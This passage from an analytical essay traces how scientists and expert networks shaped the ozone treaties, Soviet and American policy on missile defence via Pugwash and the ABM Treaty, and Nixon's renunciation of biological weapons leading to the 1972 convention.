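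The protocol's adjustment procedure let governments act on such findings quickly. When the parties tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, the change binds every party about six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries taking part, but they have never held such a vote. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

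The parties agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs and in 1990 to phase them out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward by four years. They also agreed to phase out HCFCs. The HFCs that replaced both turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the 2016 Kigali Amendment now requires countries to reduce them. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

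Parson and Falkner describe much the same process. Companies held the knowledge that made faster cuts possible, and the panels collected it and gave it to governments in a form they could trust. Parson can explain why companies with an interest in delay helped to show that delay was unnecessary, which Falkner cannot easily do. Engineers on the committees gained early information and a say in the findings, and their employers no longer expected to keep CFCs for long. Parson's account is less useful for the years before the panels existed, when somebody had to persuade governments to create them.

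The panels have much less influence over funding. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report from the parties' meeting in Kigali in November 2026, gives TEAP's estimate of developing countries' needs for 2027 to 2029 as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat announced that governments had agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The Secretariat called this adequate, but it is little more than half the low end of TEAP's estimate.

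Whether science or industry mattered more depends on the stage. Industry did not help put ozone on the agenda and opposed those who did. By the time DuPont changed sides, scientists and campaigners had made regulation likely enough to be worth preparing for, and DuPont's support then made a treaty easier to reach. After 1987, scientific findings gave governments the reason to abolish CFCs, while companies largely determined how fast they could do it and what replaced the chemicals.

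### The ozone layer in 2026

The executive summary of the UN's 2026 assessment has appeared, and NOAA expects the full report at the end of the year. The latest full assessment, from 2022, projected that if current policies stay in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives these dates and reports that ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

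The ozone hole varies a great deal with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, and ozone over the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units on 17 October. Even so, NOAA reports that the hole would have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels.

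A more lasting problem is that the protocol still exempts ozone-destroying chemicals produced as *feedstocks*, raw materials that factories convert into other products such as plastics. Governments allowed this because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that continuing emissions are setting back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

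The protocol's scientists have also found more HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that escapes from some chemical plants, in the atmosphere than countries' reports can account for. At Kigali, the parties asked the scientific panel for further analysis and encouraged governments to share their data voluntarily. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in the regions with the fewest, many of which are in the global South.

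## Nuclear arms control: did scientists change Soviet policy on missile defence?

The ozone treaties dealt with chemicals that few heads of government had thought about. Nuclear weapons are a harder test for expert networks, because leaders already had strong views about war and had generals to advise them. If Krebs is right that leaders do not rely on experts for basic security questions, scientists should have had little influence here. Physicists first tried to put the bomb under international control within a year of building it, and failed. In the 1960s a network of scientists pursued a much narrower aim, to limit missile defences, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do so. Historians know a good deal about how American officials came to accept the idea, but far less about why Soviet leaders did.

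### The failure of 1946

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy. It took technical advice from a five-member board led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned electricity company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, was the board's only physicist and shaped most of its report.

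The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The board proposed instead that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Inspectors would then not need to judge a plant's purpose, because any government running such a plant would be in violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would still need a long time to build bombs, and others would have time to respond.

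President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan at the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban and destroy the weapons and discuss controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet consent.

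The plan would probably have failed even if Baruch had dropped his position on the veto, which people often blame. The American timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its main military advantage with no means of checking what anyone else was doing. Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and there is little sign that he would have stopped it for any plan on offer.

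The sceptics' explanation fits this failure well. The problem was new and technical, officials were unsure what to do, and the experts had excellent access to one government, but that was not enough. They had no partners on the Soviet side, where the physicists who could have followed Oppenheimer's reasoning were building Stalin's bomb and could not discuss his ideas with Americans.

### The Pugwash Conferences

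In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than planned and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. One of the crew died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in July 1957 at Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. They wanted to influence governments, keep scientists in touch across the Cold War divide and educate the public. They attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Such meetings became an early form of *Track II diplomacy*, unofficial talks between well-placed people from rival states.

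The scientists met in Pugwash because Cyrus Eaton, an American steel and railway magnate, owned a lodge there and would pay. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, recounts that Russell's group at first declined his offer, along with one from the shipowner Aristotle Onassis, who wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. They planned to meet in New Delhi until the Suez crisis disrupted travel. Eaton then paid for all of the first two conferences, and his office typed the papers and sent out the proceedings. But he was a friend of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and newspapers wrote of "Eaton's Pugwash Scientists". In 1960 the American organisers publicly broke with him because they feared for their reputations at home. During the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid for each conference.

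The Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash to promote its own disarmament proposals. Party officials and the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences supervised the delegation, decided who could travel and told members what to argue. At the Moscow conference of 1960, the delegates called for complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, as instructed. Their leader, the chemist Aleksandr Topchiev, usually brought Vladimir Pavlichenko, whom Sachse calls "his KGB man". In *Party, Peers, Publicity*, the historian Fabian Lüscher describes these scientists as having overlapping loyalties. To be useful to their Western colleagues, delegates had to do more than repeat the party's line, but they could lose their places if they ignored it.

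This control limited what the conferences could do. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later became a dissident, wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and 1982. According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, he criticised both Soviet science diplomacy and how Pugwash conducted its East-West dialogue. But a closely supervised delegation was also a fairly reliable way to get a message to the Soviet government, which would want to know what the Americans had said.

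Western governments interfered as well. Britain's Foreign Office first dismissed the conferences as communist fronts and later tried to influence who attended. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) records that in the early 1960s the State Department barred some American government advisers from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name.

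Those separate talks went ahead in 1964 as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Large conferences were a poor place to change anyone's mind, but the study group let a few people from each country argue at length. Its American organiser, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, also belonged to a local arms control seminar. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and the economist Thomas Schelling among the seminar's participants. Kissinger and Bundy both later served as national security adviser. Kubbig (1998), who studied Pugwash's records, credits the scientists with breaking the ice during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but finds that the conferences had clear limits as a channel.

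### Why a defence might make war more likely

By the early 1960s, some American specialists had come to believe that *anti-ballistic missiles* (ABMs), interceptors designed to shoot down incoming missiles, would make a country less safe, although most people would expect the opposite.

Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and a surprise attack on either side's bases would destroy 700 of its missiles. The victim could still fire the remaining 300 at the attacker's cities. Neither side attacks, because no government could consider that outcome a victory.

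One of the rivals then places 250 interceptors around its cities, each able to stop one warhead. If it strikes first, only 50 of the 300 warheads fired in reply will get through. To be sure of landing 300 again, the other side needs 550 missiles to survive the attack. If a first strike still destroys 70 per cent of its missiles, it must own about 1,830, or 830 more than before, to offset 250 interceptors. It could respond more cheaply by putting two warheads on each missile. The 300 surviving missiles would then carry 600 warheads, of which 350 would get through. Either way, the country that built the defence has more warheads aimed at it than before. The other side also has to plan years ahead, before it knows how well the interceptors work, so even a poor defence could have this effect.

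The other danger arises in a crisis. Suppose both countries have 250 interceptors around their cities and neither has yet added missiles. The table shows how many warheads would land on a country's cities if it struck first and its rival retaliated, and how many could land if it waited and its rival fired all its missiles at those cities.

| | No defences | 250 interceptors on each side |
|---|---|---|
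| It strikes first | 300 | 50 |
| It waits | 1,000 | 750 |

Without missile defences, a country faces ruin whether it fires first or waits, so its leader has little to gain by acting quickly. With defences, a leader who believes war is coming anyway might hope to survive by firing first. The rival's leader can reason the same way, and may fire early for fear of being too late.

This is the *strategic stability* argument, and it depends on what the interceptors protect. If they guarded missile bases instead of cities, more missiles would survive a surprise attack, so an enemy would have less reason to attack first. The argument also assumes that leaders would think this way under extreme pressure, which nobody has been able to test.

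### American specialists and their idea

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest argument for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), drawing partly on archives in Moscow. He argues that Americans worked out the case against missile defence and persuaded Soviet scientists of it at Pugwash and related meetings, and that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders to accept limits they would otherwise have resisted. The evidence is thinner for the scientists' influence on their leaders than for the earlier steps.

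The evidence is strong on the American side. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) attributes the idea of nuclear arms control to an American epistemic community that developed it at home before it spread to the Soviet Union. One member, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, had helped to run a study of American defences for President Eisenhower in 1957. The study convinced him that no defence could prevent an enormous loss of life if the Soviet Union was determined to match it. Wiesner later became President Kennedy's science adviser and attended several Pugwash conferences. Americans therefore used Pugwash to pass on an argument they had already developed.

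The American experts did not all agree. Adler describes the community as several factions that shared some common ground against rivals, and some prominent strategists wanted missile defences. Haas expects experts to have influence when they largely agree, but here the government had to choose between them.

Politics affected that choice. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, explains that President Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences while he was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. He also feared that conservatives would attack him if the United States held back alone. A treaty with Moscow would deal with both problems. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also had strategic reasons, but the specialists' idea certainly suited Johnson politically.

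### Persuading Soviet scientists

In January 1964 the American electrical engineer Jack Ruina and the American physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the argument at a Pugwash conference in India. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who had succeeded Topchiev as head of the Soviet group, was apparently unconvinced. He met American scientists again in smaller gatherings that year and became more sympathetic. Two Americans who knew him before and after these meetings thought the conversations had changed his view. Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet research on nuclear fusion, also came to favour a limit on ABMs.

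The argument would have been unfamiliar to most of the Soviet group. Soviet military planners still aimed to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent, so a weapon that rewarded striking first was not obviously a problem to them. Evangelista and colleagues stress that the Soviet participants did not start with the American view of deterrence and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash for many years, told Spencer in *The impact of Pugwash* that the conferences at first served largely to educate scientists from both countries. He cited missile defence as a case where this effect was visible.

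Much of this account comes from the memories of people who were proud of what they had done. But they broadly agree on the timing, and Millionshchikov changed his mind within months of the meetings that supposedly persuaded him. This is good evidence that Americans influenced the views of a few important Soviet scientists.

Some Soviet scientists reached the same view without going to Pugwash. In July 1967 Sakharov, then still working on weapons, wrote a secret letter urging the leadership to accept the American offer of a joint halt to missile defence. The authorities refused his request to publish an article on the subject. The argument could therefore have reached Moscow through American journals alone, but articles written for Americans explained why missile defence was bad for the United States. Over several days of conversation, an American could make the case in terms of Soviet interests,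 and a Soviet listener could judge whether he meant it.

### Reaching Soviet leaders

Soviet scientists were well placed to pass the argument on. Evangelista points out that the respect they had gave them privileged access to the leadership, while American scientists competed with many other groups for attention. Scientists who attended Pugwash knew members of the government's arms control commission. Their superior at the Academy of Sciences, Mstislav Keldysh, was close to the leaders, and at an important meeting on offensive missiles he argued for a strategy based on deterrence.

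The Soviet government also followed the scientists' discussions. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke in favour of limiting ABMs and a Soviet military official spoke against it, and political leaders heard about the disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group that December, and Pavlichenko could report through the KGB.

Historians lack a record of anyone from Pugwash making the case to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, or Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, and of how they responded. Sakharov's letter is one of the few direct appeals that historians can cite, and he was not part of the Pugwash group. Soviet policymaking was so secretive that this gap is little evidence for or against Pugwash's influence. Kraft and colleagues warn that this influence is hard to assess in any country, because many relevant papers remain classified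 and the conferences worked informally.

The most confident Soviet claim about Pugwash's influence dates from September 1972, when Millionshchikov reported to the Academy's leadership on fifteen years of Pugwash. He said its proposals had contributed to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. Because he was trying to justify continued government support, he had a strong reason to list as many agreements as he could. The report shows that he thought Soviet officials would find the claim credible, but it does not show that the claim was true.

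Soviet leaders therefore very likely heard the argument through their own scientists, but it is much less certain that it persuaded them.

### Why did Moscow change its mind?

Soviet policy did change. In June 1967 McNamara put the case against missile defence to Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it because he saw defences as a way to save lives and thought the two countries should limit offensive weapons instead. When American negotiators proposed very low limits on anti-ballistic missiles in April 1970, the Soviet side accepted the principle at once. In May 1972 Brezhnev and President Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites of 100 interceptors, one around its capital and the other around a missile base. A 1974 agreement reduced this to one site.

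Some Soviet officials had by then begun to describe missile defence as destabilising, as the scientists did. Kosygin had regarded it as protective, so the scientists may have changed how these officials saw it. But the officials may have adopted the language because they wanted a deal, as negotiators often do. Soviet leaders had also heard the argument from McNamara, and would hear it again from American diplomats, so they did not need Pugwash to learn it.

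Soviet leaders had other reasons to agree. The Soviet Union had begun building a defence around Moscow, but its 64 interceptors could not have stopped a large attack, and Soviet reviews of more ambitious schemes had been discouraging. If Brezhnev thought a nationwide defence was impossible, he would lose almost nothing by giving it up. He and Kosygin were also eager for an arms control success. Evangelista himself lists the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and memories of the Second World War among the conditions that favoured restraint.

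Doubts about the technology explain why the two sides reached this particular agreement better than a general wish for an agreement does, since a leader who expected a good defence within ten years would probably have looked for something else to concede. But it is unclear how widely Soviet leaders shared those doubts. Evangelista believes there was still a good deal of misplaced optimism in Moscow, in which case the scientists' warnings may well have been decisive. Soviet leaders would probably have signed without Pugwash, however, if their technical advisers had already dismissed missile defence. The surviving evidence does not clearly favour either view.

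These explanations also overlap. In 1964 the American scientists told their Soviet colleagues both that ABMs would not stop a determined enemy and that building them would speed up the arms race. A Soviet leader might have ignored the second point and acted on the first, which was also expert advice and could have come partly from the same scientists. That would weaken the claim that Pugwash taught the Kremlin a new theory of nuclear war, but scientists would still have had considerable influence over Soviet policy.

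### Arms control as competition

John Maurer's study of the American side is a reason not to assume that people who sign the same treaty share the same ideas. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control. Some people want *disarmament*, because they think weapons and the interests behind them lead to war. Others want *stability*, because they think certain weapons make it tempting to attack. Still others want *advantage*, because they think peace depends on their own side being stronger than its aggressive rivals.

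Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union, and believed that American computers and electronics would eventually allow the United States to build a far better missile defence than the Soviets could. In March 1969 Laird proposed a twelve-site system called Safeguard. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and the chief arms control negotiator, Gerard Smith, thought such defences were dangerous and wanted to stop them.

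Opposition in Congress led Laird and Packard to begin supporting a strict treaty. Physicists such as Hans Bethe testified against Safeguard, and people living near the planned sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors close by. In August 1969 the Senate split 50-50 on paying for the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie in its favour. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get twelve sites any time soon. If Congress would pay for only two, they wanted the Soviet Union held to two as well. The American proposal of April 1970 therefore had the support of both people who thought missile defence was dangerous and people who hoped to build much more of it later.

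Laird and Packard soon regretted their offer. When it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites to protect missile bases, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and later a plan that would give the United States thousands of interceptors and the Soviet Union a single site in Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, decided that the Soviet side would accept only equal numbers. Laird's camp did win the right to keep testing and a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

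Maurer's account therefore makes it harder to credit the treaty to a shared theory, even in the United States, where the theory began. It also gives sceptics another explanation of Soviet behaviour. If Soviet leaders shared Laird's opinion of American electronics, they had good reason to limit an arms race they expected to lose, whatever they thought about stability.

But the scientists still mattered in his account. Laird accepted a low limit because Congress would not pay for a high one, and scientists had helped to stir up that opposition. Their influence on the Senate is better documented than their influence on Brezhnev, and it may have mattered more. They influenced senators largely through public protest, which is closer to the campaigning Keck and Sikkink describe than to private expert advice.

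### The test ban and Reagan's missile defence

Scientists had already achieved some success with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Sachse thinks that contacts made through Pugwash helped keep the talks alive through crises over Berlin and Cuba. Wiesner, for instance, got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at official talks in Geneva.

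The network was less successful with underground tests. Seismometers could detect large explosions at a distance, but governments disagreed over how to tell small ones from earthquakes. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash suggested sealed automatic recording stations, and Khrushchev took up the idea. He also offered two or three inspections a year, apparently believing the Americans would accept this, but they wanted at least seven. Informal talks may have added to the misunderstanding, because a private hint can sound like an official offer. The historian Paul Rubinson argues that scientists on both sides, including some at Pugwash, helped to keep deterrence dominant and so made a complete test ban impossible.

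Missile defence became an issue again in March 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan to intercept Soviet missiles from space. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov then set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists within the Soviet Academy. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, recall that Sagdeev led several of its studies, in which the committee advised the government not to build its own system because finding ways to get past an American one would be much cheaper. Some Soviet weapons designers had been promoting orbiting interceptors, so the committee was arguing against a real alternative.

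The three physicists took part in these events and naturally view them favourably. Still, the route from advice to policy is easier to trace than in the 1960s. Soviet leaders had asked Velikhov to help review earlier proposals for missile defence, and he became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. The Soviet Union never built a full counterpart to Reagan's system, but its weak economy gave it good reason to choose the cheaper option regardless of the scientists' advice. Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces*, finds Evangelista's case for the scientists' influence strong, and contrasts it with the popular view that Reagan's military spending forced Gorbachev to change course.

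The scientists also helped with *verification*, checking that others are keeping an agreement. In 1986 Velikhov and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, placed American seismologists and their instruments around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The next year he took members of Congress to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the United States had called a violation of the ABM Treaty. The visitors thought the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defence. It appeared to be an early-warning radar, but the treaty did not allow one in that location. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down.

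### The end of the ABM Treaty and New START

The treaty lasted thirty years but did not stop the arms race. The United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, the Soviet Union soon did the same, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. Congress had so little interest in missile defence that it voted to close the one American site in 1975, just as it was coming into full operation. The treaty may therefore have prevented few defences that either country would otherwise have built in the 1970s. Its greater value was probably diplomatic, because it showed that the two rivals could negotiate limits on their most important weapons.

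People who wanted arms control to give the United States an advantage had always considered the treaty temporary. By the late 1990s many of them believed that missile defence technology was ready, and they worried about missiles from smaller states such as North Korea. President Clinton tried to renegotiate the treaty, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, using a clause that Laird's allies had insisted on, and the United States left six months later. The strategic stability argument had not changed, and most of its supporters opposed withdrawal, but they no longer had allies who wanted the treaty for other reasons.

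Russia's response partly bore out their warnings. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal. But the total number of American and Russian warheads kept falling for years after 2002, contrary to a simple version of the argument. American defences remained small, and both countries had many more old weapons than they needed.

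New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after invading Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). It had been the last agreement limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. The Trump administration is again proposing interceptors in orbit, and China, which never accepted limits of this kind, is enlarging its arsenal. In 2023 Evangelista asked whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had, and whether those leaders could act on such advice if the rest of the security establishment opposed it.

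## Biological weapons: how far a few advisers can carry a ban

The ban on biological weapons began with even fewer people than the campaign to limit missile defences, which needed allies in Washington and Moscow. Most of these people advised a single government. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up America's biological weapons, and less than three years later governments signed an international treaty banning them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, often gets much of the credit.

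### A summer job in Washington

Meselson was already well known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself when he joined the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as a summer consultant in 1963. Paul Doty, who later organised the Soviet-American study group on disarmament, had nominated him. The agency wanted him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, that he knew nothing about that subject and asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead.

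An officer showed Meselson round Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, and explained that anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was a good reason to give up anthrax weapons. Most countries could not afford a nuclear arsenal, which gave the United States a large part of its military advantage. If American scientists developed a cheap weapon that could kill on a similar scale, poorer countries would eventually copy it, and the United States would be less safe even if its own version stayed the best.

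The argument appealed to American self-interest, so officials who had no moral objection to germ warfare could still accept it. But it only showed that the United States should not lead the way in developing the weapons. Other governments could still develop them on their own.

At first, almost no senior officials were interested. The agency's director suggested that the White House study the matter, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that his staff were too busy. Then West Germany's defence minister asked for the power to use American chemical weapons stored on German soil. Cabinet members needed background reading to decide on that request, and Meselson had papers ready.

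### Five thousand signatures

In September 1966, 22 American scientists, including seven Nobel prize winners, started a petition to President Johnson. Meselson was one of the main organisers. They delivered it on 14 February 1967 with more than 5,000 signatures, 17 of them from Nobel winners, according to their press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967). They wanted a high-level study of policy on chemical and biological weapons and a promise that the United States would not use them first. They also objected to the riot gas and crop-killing chemicals that American forces were using in Vietnam. A covering letter urged the government to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

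Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, met the organisers that morning and was impressed. In *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Hornig (1967) assured the president that they were not simply disguising an attack on the war. He suggested a public promise of no first use that would not cover riot gas or herbicides. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had already agreed to the wording of such a statement but preferred not to push it over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Johnson marked neither of the two options at the end of Hornig's memo.

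The petitioners had prestige, numbers and a sympathetic adviser close to the president, but the chiefs' objections still outweighed these advantages, as the sceptics would expect. However, the petitioners also asked the army to stop using chemicals it was relying on in the middle of a war, which was a harder request than a ban on germ weapons alone.

### Nixon's review

By 1969 these weapons were becoming a political embarrassment. The year before, thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and members of Congress had begun to ask what else the army was doing. On 30 April Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked Henry Kissinger for an immediate review of the whole subject. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Laird expected the criticism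 to grow. Scientists had helped to create that criticism, though the formal request for a review came from the head of the Pentagon.

Meselson now had a friend in the White House, Kissinger. The two had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard, eaten lunch in the same kitchen and attended the same arms control seminar. After the election they ran into each other at Boston airport, and Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, a new novel about a deadly microbe from space. Meselson says Kissinger passed it to Nixon, who was struck by it.

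Meselson described the friendship differently at the time. On the day after Nixon's announcement, the *New York Times* called him a close friend and neighbour of the man he had been advising. Meselson (1969) apologised in a letter, apparently to Kissinger, and said he didn't know where in Cambridge his correspondent had lived. An adviser who seems to boast can quickly lose his access, so he had good reason to play the friendship down. Fifty years later, he may also have remembered it as closer than it was.

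Kissinger had other sources of scientific advice. The president of the Salk Institute wrote to him about a meeting that July of 29 specialists, most of whom Kissinger already knew (Slater, 1969). Nixon's own Science Advisory Committee had recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks, and his science adviser repeated this advice in October.

The experts also had the kind of opening that Haas describes. In *U.S. Policy on CW–BW*, a summary for the review, Kissinger's National Security Council staff admitted that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

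Yet many people in the armed forces had their own doubts about biological weapons. Commanders could not predict the effects of an attack well enough to plan around them, and disease might spread to their own side. Meselson told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the services in its products. The United States also did not need biological weapons as a deterrent, because it could threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used them. The review found no compelling military advantage in keeping them. Laird wanted to limit the work to defence, and State Department officials advised their secretary to support him. The Joint Chiefs were reluctant, but Meselson thought they mainly disliked the precedent of giving anything up.

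On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. His formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), began by requiring officials to refer to two separate programmes instead of "chemical and biological warfare". Laird had wanted this for months, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Part of the appeal was probably that the army still valued its chemical weapons, which would be easier to defend once the public stopped associating them with germs.

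Nixon also expected political credit. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this.

### How much did Meselson add?

The best evidence of his personal influence concerns a smaller decision about toxin weapons. Toxins are poisons, such as snake venom, that living things produce, though chemists can make some of them artificially. Nixon's announcement had not mentioned them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxin weapons, the State Department wanted to give them up, and Laird wanted to keep only those that used artificially made toxins. Kissinger's paper for the president recommended Laird's position.

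In January 1970 Meselson wrote *What Policy for Toxins?*, which the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists among the key documents. The paper was mostly technical, but Meselson added a section on the president's credibility, quoting a *Washington Post* editorial that had struck him. The editorial asked how a president who had renounced nerve gas could accept botulism. In February Nixon renounced toxins, however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part of the paper that had mattered to the president.

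Meselson told that story half a century later, and he makes other slips in the same interview, such as naming Reagan as the president behind the 1969 missile defence debate. Still, Nixon did go further than Kissinger had recommended, and Kissinger's assistant had marked up a copy of the paper. If the story is right, Meselson won the argument with a line from a newspaper. He says he would not normally have included it, because he saw himself as a scientific and military adviser, not a politician. The tactic fits what Keck and Sikkink call accountability politics, since it held a leader to what he had already promised.

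Nixon's main decision would probably have been much the same without Meselson. Laird, the State Department and the president's science advisers all supported ending the offensive programme, and few people in the military were prepared to fight hard for it. Meselson and his colleagues probably deserve more credit for the fact that a review took place. They had kept working on an obscure subject for six years, and when Laird and Kissinger wanted options, the scientists had already worked them out. Meselson's advice to others is "Go to the top", but he doubts he could have done so without knowing Kissinger.

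### The British draft

By 1968, diplomats in Geneva had made little progress in dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, largely because armies still thought chemical weapons were useful. That year Britain, which had dropped its own offensive biological programme in the 1950s, proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. It presented a draft in the summer of 1969, some months before Nixon's announcement. Britain was the sponsor state, and Nixon's decision gave its proposal the backing of a great power.

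The Soviet Union insisted for more than a year that chemical and biological weapons be banned together. In March 1971 it abruptly reversed its position and offered a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. The two superpowers presented identical texts that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up equipment for using them in war and promise not to help anyone else obtain such weapons. Whether a microbe is allowed depends on its purpose, so a vaccine company may keep a dangerous one that an army may not keep for attack. Because the treaty does not list forbidden microbes, it automatically covers organisms nobody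 had discovered or made in 1972.

The disadvantage is that an inspector would have to judge why a laboratory was doing its work. The same problem had led Oppenheimer's board to propose international ownership of nuclear plants in 1946, but nobody seriously proposed this for the world's hospitals, breweries and vaccine factories.

The convention's list of prohibitions also omits the use of biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol already covered it. Many parties to the protocol had reserved the right to retaliate with such weapons, however, and in 1996 the convention's members agreed that any use would break the convention too.

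### Why governments signed without inspections

The British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a country had used biological weapons. The superpowers removed this power, which left complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders would not accept foreign inspectors on their territory. American officials doubted that inspectors would find much, since a weapons programme could use the same equipment as civilian research.

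The United States accepted an unverified treaty largely because it had already given up its own biological weapons. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would face Soviet weapons with none of its own, but that would also be true without a treaty. By this reasoning, it had almost nothing to lose by signing, and it would gain if the treaty discouraged even a few governments from starting a programme. The same reasoning would not have worked for missile defence, where each side was giving up something it might otherwise have built and satellites could check the result.

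The calculation left out two dangers. A treaty might make governments complacent about a threat they could not see, and a Soviet leader might value a secret programme more once the Americans had closed theirs.

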